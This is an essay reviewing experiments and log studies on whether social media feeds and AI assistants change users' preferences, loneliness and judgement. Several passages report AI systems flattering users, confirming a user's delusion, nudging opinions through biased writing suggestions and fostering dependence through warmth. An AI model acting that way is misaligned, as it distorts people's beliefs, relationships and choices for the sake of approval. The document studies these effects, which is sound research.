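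The results are evidence against the simplest versions of the simulations, in which every article or video moves a user's tastes a little and a recommender can exploit the drift. People's political attitudes seem to resist small changes in a feed, at least at first. The three experiments are otherwise compatible. The X algorithm as a whole didn't affect hostility between the parties, but an intervention aimed at hostile posts did. So asking whether "the algorithm" changes people isn't very informative unless we say which change to the feed we mean.

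### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

The most direct evidence about assistants comes from a 28-day trial that Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They ran it with OpenAI, which gave them access to the conversations. Participants talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick one or more of "a chatbot", "a human online", "a human in person" and "no preference".

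| Assigned conversations | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Chose a person, day 1 | Chose a person, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group and 9.5 in the open-ended group, and fell by 1.2 in the non-personal group. The share choosing a person fell by 10.3 points in the personal group, 5.4 in the open-ended group and 1.5 in the non-personal group. The personal and open-ended groups both moved towards AI significantly more than the non-personal group did, but only the personal group moved away from people significantly more.

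This is closer to a measured preference shift than anything in the feed experiments. It compares options directly, and whom to confide in matters more in most people's lives than which clips they watch. But most people in every group still chose a person at the end. In the personal group, the two final figures add to 115.5%, so at least 15.5% must have ticked both. Some participants may have added ChatGPT to the people they already talked to.

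The groups also differed at the start. On day 1, 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. If each group had about 330 people, chance would rarely produce such a gap. Dropout may help explain it. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 did enough of the tasks and surveys to be included, and people who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives may have been especially likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjust for each person's initial answer, which accounts for the gap but not for the possibility that the people who stayed were also the most ready to change.

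The open-ended group comes closest to ordinary use. Emotional support made up only about 10% of its conversations, against 43% in the personal group, yet it shifted towards AI nearly as much. Perhaps a few personal conversations are enough to cause the shift, or perhaps they have more effect when people start them for their own reasons.

The researchers also looked for features of the conversations that correlated with the shift. Participants whose ChatGPT validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end, and the odds roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in validation. But the researchers did not randomise validation, so people who were already growing to like ChatGPT may have told it more about their troubles and received more sympathy as a result.

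### A new taste, or learning what AI is good at?

Someone who finds ChatGPT a better listener than she expected may choose it more often without any change in what she fundamentally wants. Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments suggest that this kind of learning explains at least part of the shift. In two of them, the researchers analysed answers from 944 people who had each spent five minutes texting about a recent emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger, both instructed to be supportive. Participants rated the support they expected beforehand and the support they received afterwards on a 7-point scale. Among those who talked to the AI, the rating rose by about 1.1 points. Among people who had wanted to talk to a human, it rose to the level that people who favoured AI had given beforehand.

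Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. Most of this gap came from a change in the second group, where the share preferring AI had been about 62% before the conversation. These people found strangers much less judgmental than they had feared, and became more willing to talk to another one. In the group that talked to the AI, the share preferring AI rose by only 2 or 3 points, from about 68%.

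This is good news about strangers, and it suggests a worry about the 28-day trial. Its participants talked with ChatGPT every day, but the study gave them no matching conversations with people. Even if they drew sensible conclusions from their experience, they were getting far more new evidence about ChatGPT than about people. A person can come to rank the two wrongly this way without anyone deceiving her or changing her fundamental preferences. Ruth, who came to prefer her assistant to her friends, may have learned a great deal about the assistant while her impressions of her friends went out of date.

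Experience is also a less neutral guide than it seems, because what people wanted beforehand can affect how they judge the same kind of support. In the short experiments, people who had chosen AI rated their conversation with it more highly than people who had wanted a human but got the AI. An automated rater found no difference between the two groups in how empathetic the AI's replies were.

Learning that ChatGPT was good doesn't easily explain why the share of participants who chose a person fell by 10 points in the personal group of the 28-day trial. Participants could tick several options, so they could have chosen ChatGPT and still ticked "human". Some may have read the question as asking for their favourite. Others may have lost some of their wish to confide in people. Researchers could test this by giving participants new evidence, such as a month of equally easy conversations with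 a friend, and seeing whether their old preference returned. If it did, the shift was probably mostly learning. Otherwise, a change in taste would be more plausible, though habit could also explain it.

### When wanting and liking come apart

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to seek it). The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes he no longer much enjoys. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether a companion-like AI could separate wanting from liking.

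The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At the warmest of five settings, the model joked, professed emotions, disclosed things about itself and showed interest in the user as a friend might. At the coldest, it was formal and impersonal. Users couldn't change their setting through conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these settings and asked them to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the model had access to earlier conversations.

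In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the warm models less engaging and the cold ones more so.

By contrast, the warm models increased wanting. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations were over. These ratings averaged about 6 points higher with the warm models, and the difference grew over the month. At the end, people who had used the warm models also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Moderately warm models had the strongest effects, and the warmest put some people off.

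Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, based on changes in their ratings. That figure includes users of every version, so it doesn't measure the effect of warmth. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more person showed this pattern. The difference was about one more person for every 11 when the comparison was between people who discussed emotional matters with a warm model and people who discussed policy with a cold one.

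The paper calls this pattern "dependency", which may be too strong a word. The sadness question is a rather indirect measure of wanting, and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Some participants may have been sorry that an enjoyable paid study was ending. This can't explain why the warm models produced more sadness than the cold ones, but it could explain some of the increase over time. Although participants' enjoyment of the warm models fell, they still liked them slightly better than the cold ones at the end.

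Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who treats a user's wants as a guide to her welfare. The woman who gave up novels both wants to scroll and likes it, so counting satisfied desires and counting pleasure lead to the same conclusion about her welfare. A person who wants a companion more and enjoys it less is better off if we count satisfied desires but worse off if we count pleasure. Her case is a mild version of Parfit's example of a drug that creates cravings without giving any pleasure.

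After four weeks, there was no measurable average difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models (0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way). People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm model, but this benefit also shrank. Those who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. If people come to want more of something that makes little difference to how they feel, the main loss is probably the time they could have spent on other things.

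Some of the new desire may rest on new beliefs. Users of the warm models saw the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points, and became more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, by 5 points. Someone who seeks a chatbot's company partly because she thinks it has feelings has a derived preference, which might weaken if she stopped believing that.

The experiment also shows why a company could easily choose the wrong version. If it trained its assistant on ratings of first conversations, as developers often do, it would see the 11-point lead and make the assistant warmer. If it followed users for longer, it would see the lead shrink, but it might still make the assistant warmer if it judged success by whether people wanted to come back.

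### Flattery and biased writing assistants

The assistants in these trials affected whom people wanted to talk to, but an assistant can also affect how people treat others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an AI for eight rounds. Half got a version that endorsed their actions about as readily as commercial models do, and half got one that didn't.

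The people who talked to the flattering version became more certain that they had been in the right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were larger in a separate experiment, in which 804 people read about an imaginary conflict and one reply from an AI. Flattering replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants, and again found that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to make amends.

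The first outcome is a belief about who was right, and the second is an intention that may follow from that belief. A man who decides not to apologise because the AI has convinced him that he did nothing wrong may still want to treat his brother fairly just as much as before. The experiments measured both outcomes straight after the conversation and didn't check whether anyone apologised.

Participants rated the flattering AI's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. This is a serious problem for the test of whether people are better off as judged by themselves, at least if the test doesn't require them to be well informed. For the imaginary conflicts, the researchers had a standard that didn't depend on the user. They chose cases from an online forum whose members had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, so by that standard participants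 rated the worse answers higher. The real conflicts had no such check, and some of those participants may have been in the right, in which case telling them so would have helped them.

Flattery by AI models is common enough to matter. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading models on 2,000 forum posts in which the community had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

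Software can also change people's opinions while helping to express them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, perhaps only because accepting a suggestion is easier than typing. But their answers to a later survey, which they completed without the assistant, leaned the same way. The researchers measured opinions soon after the task, so the study shows that such influence is possible but not whether it lasts. This kind of influence differs from a feed's because the argument appears in the user's own post, where she may find it harder to recognise as someone else's.

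### What random assignment settles

The original argument about the woman and her feed assumed that the feed had changed her preferences. Random assignment can establish that a system changed the preferences of a group, because the control group shows roughly what the others would have wanted had they used the alternative system. A survey of satisfied users can't show this. On this evidence, feeds and assistants sometimes change what people think and what they say they want, usually by a few points.

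An experiment like this can't show that a system changed a particular person's preferences. Ruth couldn't cite the 28-day trial to show that an assistant had turned her away from her friends, because most participants still chose people and some would have changed their answers anyway. Changes in opposite directions can also offset each other in group figures. A fall of 10 percentage points could mean that 10 people in 100 stopped choosing a person, or that 20 stopped and 10 others started.

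The trials also say little about how long the changes last.

| Trial | Exposure | Outcome closest to a preference | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | About 7 weeks | Ranking of policy priorities | End of the assigned period |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 7 days | Warmth towards the other party | The day after |
| Liu and colleagues | About 23 minutes | Attitude to a policy | Straight after |
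| Shi and colleagues | 28 days | Whom to talk to about personal issues | Day 28 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Intention to seek AI companionship | Final session |
| Cheng and colleagues | 8 rounds of conversation | Willingness to repair a conflict | Straight after |

None of these measurements could show whether a change faded within two weeks or lasted for years. That matters for welfare, since a preference that disappears when the experiment ends is more like a mood than like the woman's new way of life. The experiments also compare one version of a system with another, such as a warm model with a cold one. To estimate the no-system baseline, researchers have to get people to stop using the system.

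More participants wouldn't show whether a shift was bad for the people it affected. Two people could accept every figure from the 28-day trial and still disagree. One might say that some lonely participants had gained an assistant they could confide in at any hour, while the other might say that these participants had begun to lose the habit of confiding in friends. A longer trial could help with the factual part of this disagreement by recording whether participants saw less of their friends and how they felt as a result. The rest depends on whether close friendship is good for people who no longer much want it.

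Researchers could also ask new users on the first day of a trial whether they would welcome or mind coming to prefer AI for personal conversations, then count how many came to prefer it after saying they would mind. This would provide some evidence on the complaint about consent, even for participants who were content at the end of the month.

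## Experiments that take the system away

In a deactivation experiment, researchers randomly assign some users to stop using a system for a set time and compare them with users who continue. These trials come closest to showing the no-system baseline in real people. They also let users judge from experience. After a month away, the woman who gave up novels could compare recent evenings with and without the feed. Her verdict wouldn't be neutral, because the feed had already changed her, but it would be better informed than her answer to a satisfaction survey.

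### Two weeks without ChatGPT

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, the researchers asked 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to do so for one day. Because everyone had signed up to give up AI, people in both groups had similar reasons to say that it had done them good. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

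About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and relationships or personal reflection came up in only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. Probably few of them were much like Ruth, who came to prefer her assistant to her friends.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness, during the two weeks | −0.10 | 0.03 |
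| Loneliness, two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.02 |
| Daily social interactions | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.58 |

Most of these coefficients measure how much more one group changed than the other, but the follow-up figure compares the groups after adjusting for initial loneliness. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers varied before the trial. If loneliness scores followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.10 would move someone from the middle to a point where 54% of people were lonelier than them. The p-value of 0.03 means that if the break had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3 times in 100.

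The later figure of −0.16 doesn't show that the benefit grew. Only 442 people answered the follow-up survey, and both estimates are imprecise enough that the true effect could have been the same each time. The increase in time spent socialising was not statistically significant on average, but the gap between the groups widened significantly over the fortnight.

About 8% of the abstainers' comments on their social lives mentioned turning to people instead of ChatGPT, such as asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Of all the comments, 42% described better social interactions, 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones. Working time hardly changed, so the extra contact doesn't seem to have taken time away from work.

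The finding on loneliness is plausible but fragile. The researchers chose a sample size that would reliably detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found, although surveying people repeatedly made their estimates more precise. Also, about 14% of the abstainers dropped out, compared with 26% of the control group, perhaps because abstainers could earn an $80 bonus and the others only $5.71. Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they adjusted for this difference, but no adjustment can fully account for unmeasured reasons for dropping out.

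The longer break had no significant effect on participants' emotional state or general wellbeing. A hedonist would therefore find little evidence here that ChatGPT was making people's lives worse. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself would be more concerned, since people saw more of each other without ChatGPT.

Psychologists usually define loneliness as a gap between the company people have and the company they want, not as a preference in itself. The gap can close because people have more company or because they want less. In the trial, people had more contact and felt less lonely. But Ruth might also say she isn't lonely because she no longer wants to see her friends as much. If an assistant reduced people's wish for company, a loneliness survey could record that as an improvement. The survey is therefore least reliable for users whose preferences the system has shaped.

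The trial's closest measure of preference is how much people chose to use ChatGPT afterwards. Two weeks later, the abstainers reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their usage records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly. The records are too noisy to rule out a real difference, but they give no firm evidence that the break made people want ChatGPT less.

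### Breaks from Facebook and Instagram

Researchers have been running trials like this on social media for much longer. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Participants spent more time offline, including with family and friends, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. After the trial, they used Facebook less than the control group and asked for less money to give it up again.

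*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the emotional effects of the largest trials, which took place before the 2020 presidential election and involved 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off their platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for one. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the longer break improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in one large review improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

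The researchers also tracked which apps some participants used. Those who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other smartphone apps, and those who left Instagram spent all of it that way. The Instagram trial therefore mostly compared Instagram with other things on a phone. The earlier problem of the rival feed thus arises with real users too. The woman's alternative to scrolling was reading, but many people seem to replace one feed with another. A small effect might mean that feeds in general do little harm, or that they do similar amounts of harm.

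Smaller trials tend to find larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) combined ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants and estimated that cutting down reduced symptoms of depression by 0.25 standard deviations, about four times the Facebook effect. The outcomes and the lengths of the breaks differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the ten trials averaged about 150 people each, and a small trial is more likely to attract notice if its result is striking. The Facebook estimate, from nearly 20,000 people, seems the safer guide to the effect on a typical Facebook user.

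ConsumerAffairs' *Social media limits may not be the wellness fix young adults need* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat a 2018 study that had found benefits from limiting social media use. Young adults struggled to keep to the limits, and those who did cut back improved no more than people who carried on as normal. What people give up also seems to matter. In *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?* (Walsh, Regan and colleagues, 2024), restricting all digital media made participants less lonely and more satisfied with life. Restricting social media alone brought few benefits and more negative emotion.

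Deactivation has also had inconsistent effects on political attitudes. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, found little or no effect on people's political views or their dislike of the other party, whereas the 2018 trial had reduced polarisation. Similarly, switching off X's algorithm did not change people's views.

### Habit and self-control

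People might keep scrolling because they like it, because they have formed a habit, or because they can't stick to their plans. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tried to separate the last two. In the paper, people have formed a habit if using an app today increases their demand for it tomorrow, and they have a self-control problem if they use it more today than they would have chosen in advance.

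In their model, past use builds up a "stock" that raises later demand. The next period's stock is ρ(s + x), where s is the present stock, x is present use, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ were a half, an extra hour of use this week would add half an hour to next week's stock and a quarter of an hour to the following week's, so its effect would fade gradually.

The researchers tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded the time they spent on social media, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, people in the group still used these apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This is good evidence of habit. People had predicted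 the lasting effect fairly accurately, but they did little to prepare for it.

To measure self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily time limits that they mostly couldn't override at the last moment. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end of the experiment. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Because overuse also strengthens the habit, the model implies that eliminating self-control problems would eventually cut use by 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

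This estimate takes a person's advance plans as the standard for how much she should use an app. That is reasonable for someone who sets a limit and is glad of it, like the woman at the bus stop who opens the app while wishing she were reading. It doesn't help with the satisfied user, because if the feed has changed her plans along with her habits, she scrolls as much as she intends to and her measured self-control problem is zero.

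People also differ widely from the averages. In *Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much time they spent on their phones. The researchers estimate the cost of overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, but add that people can use something too much and still gain from it overall. The data are from 2020, before short videos took over many feeds.

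### What an asking price measures

Economists often measure that overall gain by asking how much someone would have to be paid to give up a platform. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports choice experiments with 19,923 American users of four platforms. According to Allcott and colleagues' brief, estimates based on such work put the value of a single platform to its American users at between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year.

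Suppose the woman asks for $100 to give up her feed for a month. Perhaps $70 of that is for the videos and the news of her friends that she would miss, and $30 is for the unpleasantness of breaking a habit, though we can't observe the split. She takes the money and, for the first week, is restless and keeps reaching for her phone. By the end of the month the restlessness has gone, and she asks for only $70 to stay away for another month.

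She would now accept $870 to stay away from the feed for a year, with $100 for the first month and $70 for each of the other eleven. Multiplying her first price by 12 would overstate this at $1,200. Of the $870, $30 pays for the discomfort of stopping, so the feed's benefit to her is 12 × $70 = $840. The discomfort is a harm caused by having used the feed, and counting it as a benefit would reward a company for making its product harder to leave. Parfit's addict, for example, would ask for a great deal of money to skip a morning's dose, even though he gets no pleasure from his drug.

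The price could have fallen for other reasons. Perhaps she had expected to be bored without the feed and found that she wasn't. In that case her first price of $100 was a mistake, and $70 is a better guide to what she gains from the feed. Or perhaps a month of novels revived some of her old taste for them. Then each price was right for the preferences she had when she gave it, and we again have to choose between those preferences. We can't tell from the fall in price which explanation is correct. The fall also doesn't show that the feed harmed her, since she would still want money to give it up.

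In a 2017 experiment with more than 1,765 people, a week off Facebook raised the price they put on it. The researchers thought participants might have missed the information they got there, or that Facebook might be addictive. In the 2018 trial, the price fell, perhaps because four weeks was long enough for cravings to fade. But the two experiments differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

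### Users who would rather the platform did not exist

All these prices are for leaving while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked more than 1,000 American college students what they would want if everyone left together, with real money depending on their answers. Students first named the payment they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others carried on. They then named the payment they would need if the researchers had asked other participating students at their university to deactivate too. Finally, they said whether they would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participating students deactivate, including themselves.

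| Average among current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others are asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |

The first and last rows together imply a cost of being left out. If we set the value of a world without TikTok at zero, using TikTok is worth −$24 to the average user, because she would pay $24 to have it gone for everyone. She also needs $55 to stop while others continue, so being the only person without it must be worth −$79 to her. She keeps using it because −$24 is better than −$79. For Instagram, the figures are −$6 and −$53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use something they would prefer not to exist.

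About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid for everyone to stop using the platform. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), reports that the main reason such users gave for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, people wanted to keep them, which suggests that the students didn't simply dislike technology companies.

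The students' other answers are less consistent with this. 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a shared break, perhaps because a month off with friends is more attractive than losing an app for good. The students also weren't sure that the shared deactivation would happen, and put the chance at about 45% for Instagram. Of the people who began the surveys, 43% for TikTok and 54% for Instagram declined to take part in the deactivation, and they may have valued the platforms more than those who agreed.

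Even so, this is the clearest evidence in the social media trials that a platform can leave users worse off by their own current preferences. On the comparative account of harm, whether TikTok harms these students depends on the comparison. Each is better off using it than she would be if she alone stopped, but many are worse off than they would be if nobody used it. The price a student would ask to quit alone doesn't measure that second difference. The finding doesn't settle the woman's case, because she is glad the feed exists, and her complaint would have to be about how she came to be glad.

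### Stopping is not the same as never starting

A deactivation trial can detect only effects that wear off during the break. If a feed has permanently changed what its users want, both groups in the trial will have the new preferences, because both have used it for years, and comparing them will show no change in taste. The abstainers may even be unhappier, because they miss a feed they would not have missed if they had never used it. The feed would then appear beneficial. A null result therefore can't distinguish a feed that permanently changed all its users from one that never changed any of them.

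In the ChatGPT trial, the break reduced loneliness more among people who had held their accounts longer, which suggests that length of use may matter. The time people spent on ChatGPT each day made no difference to the effect. Perhaps an assistant gradually becomes part of people's routines. But people chose when to start using ChatGPT, and early adopters may have differed from the others in ways that made a break better for them.

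When someone quits a platform but her friends stay, the baseline is worse than if the platform had never existed. If she quits Instagram, for example, she misses invitations that would otherwise have reached her by phone. With assistants, the effect could run the other way. An abstainer can ask a colleague for help, but if the colleague now sends everyone to ChatGPT, they won't have the conversation they might once have had.

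The effects of a short break may also reflect withdrawal more than life without the system. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* cites a review in which breaks increased boredom and craving as well as life satisfaction, and an experiment in which people became lonelier during the break. But *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* reports that a week's restriction didn't increase people's desire to use the sites, and cites an earlier trial in which four weeks away had no effect on loneliness. In the ChatGPT trial, the difference in social contact grew over the fortnight, so two weeks may have been too short to show the full effect.

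Volunteers for these trials are probably people who find stopping relatively easy. To take part, they had to accept $40 a week to give up ChatGPT, or $25 for Facebook or Instagram. The trials excluded anyone who wanted more, including the most devoted users. If a system changes what people want, those may be the users it has changed most.

Researchers could address the puzzle more directly by asking people to rate their lives with and without the system before the break, at the end of it, and some months later. If the woman's rating for reading rose from 3 to 7 during a month away, we would know that her preference for scrolling depended partly on continued use. If it stayed at 3, we still wouldn't know whether the feed had caused the low rating. To find out, researchers would need to follow people from before they first used the system, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, people who have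 never used AI are becoming harder to find.

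## Usage logs, surveys and what users say afterwards

Trials that take a system away leave out people who won't give it up for the money on offer. Records of ordinary use include those people and can cover millions of conversations or videos. But nobody assigned the users at random. If a man watches more political videos than he did last year, the feed may have changed him, his tastes may have changed on their own, or an election may have made him more interested in politics.

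### Conversations that may distort judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call situational disempowerment. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

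A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, judgements or actions. One Claude model screened out conversations where distortion was unlikely to be an issue, such as routine coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| What the conversation might distort | A severe case | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
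|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many parts of life | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them in the first row alone. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

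These rates are rough. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. A conversation that the model rated severe and a person rated moderate would count as a match.

Users usually asked for the verdicts and scripts that Claude gave them. They wanted to know whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or what to text back, and Claude told them when it might have helped them work out what they thought. This looks more like the case of Ruth and her assistant than like a feed that changes someone without her noticing. Among users who showed moderate or severe reliance on Claude, most had some human support with gaps in it, and about a quarter had support that had collapsed.

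To see how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions each got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This fits the trials in which people preferred a flattering AI, and it suggests that training on these ratings would reward the wrong behaviour.

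The researchers tested part of that worry using a preference model, which predicts which answers people will favour and is often used to train assistants. When they used the model to pick Claude's answers to 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the share of disempowering answers changed little. The preference model was therefore better than the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

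### Signs of regret

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that a distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. In 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600, they appeared to have acted against their own values.

Most people in the first group kept their false beliefs. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, yet users still rated this group's conversations with Claude higher than average. People in the second group had typically sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and many regretted it immediately, with remarks like "it wasn't me".

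According to Anthropic's summary, users rate these exchanges well at the time but poorly once they have acted on them. I would not put much weight on the low ratings, because the researchers identified distorted actions largely by looking for expressions of regret, and conversations chosen that way are likely to be rated poorly. Someone who sent Claude's message and was delighted with it would probably not have been counted. Many of the messages also ended in rejection or a blocked number, and people tend to regret what goes badly, whether or not it was true to their values.

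The researchers found no case in the main sample where a user's value judgements had clearly been distorted. This category is the closest to a changed preference, but the method could hardly have detected one, because it relied on users recognising in the same conversation that something had gone wrong. A man who had adopted Claude's view of what matters in a marriage, and was content with it, would have gone undetected. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about people who lose themselves in a relationship and realise it only years later.

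In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may be because people rated different kinds of conversations, rather than because Claude got worse. For example, if models make fewer basic mistakes, people have fewer to complain about, and personal conversations make up a larger share of what they rate.

### What people choose and what they say they want

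Most feeds learn mainly from users' behaviour, not from opinions they give through thumbs up or down. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well that behaviour matches what users say they want in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the first ten from each user's chronological feed. They mixed the two sets and asked users questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Users could answer yes, no or indifferent.

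Overall, users liked the ranked tweets only slightly better than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and left readers angrier, by 0.27.

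Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed from the ten tweets each user had said they most wanted. It was less angry and hostile, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that agrees with them more. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a real platform might find civil disagreement that people would welcome.

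*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's values instead of their opinions of single tweets. The researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. The accounts people followed fitted their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the kinds of post that the algorithm promoted from those accounts ran slightly against their values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure was slightly positive when the study was repeated.

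Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People's likes and reposts matched their values much more closely than their replies did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. People often reply to posts that annoy them, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so the feed could learn to show people posts they argue with. This explanation is plausible, but the personal data behind it are limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up only about 7% of such actions.

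A user whose feed is full of posts she says she doesn't want has a complaint by her own present standards, so her case avoids the puzzle. The woman who gave up novels has no such complaint, since she chooses clips and says she wants them. When there is a gap between what users choose and what they say they want, it can close because the platform starts showing them what they want or because their wants change to match the feed. If a company announced that its users' stated wishes now matched their clicks, we would have to ask which of these had happened.

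Even the chronological feed is an imperfect measure of what people would choose for themselves because, as Milli and colleagues point out, users tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them. The later experiment on X confirmed this tendency.

### Following people over time

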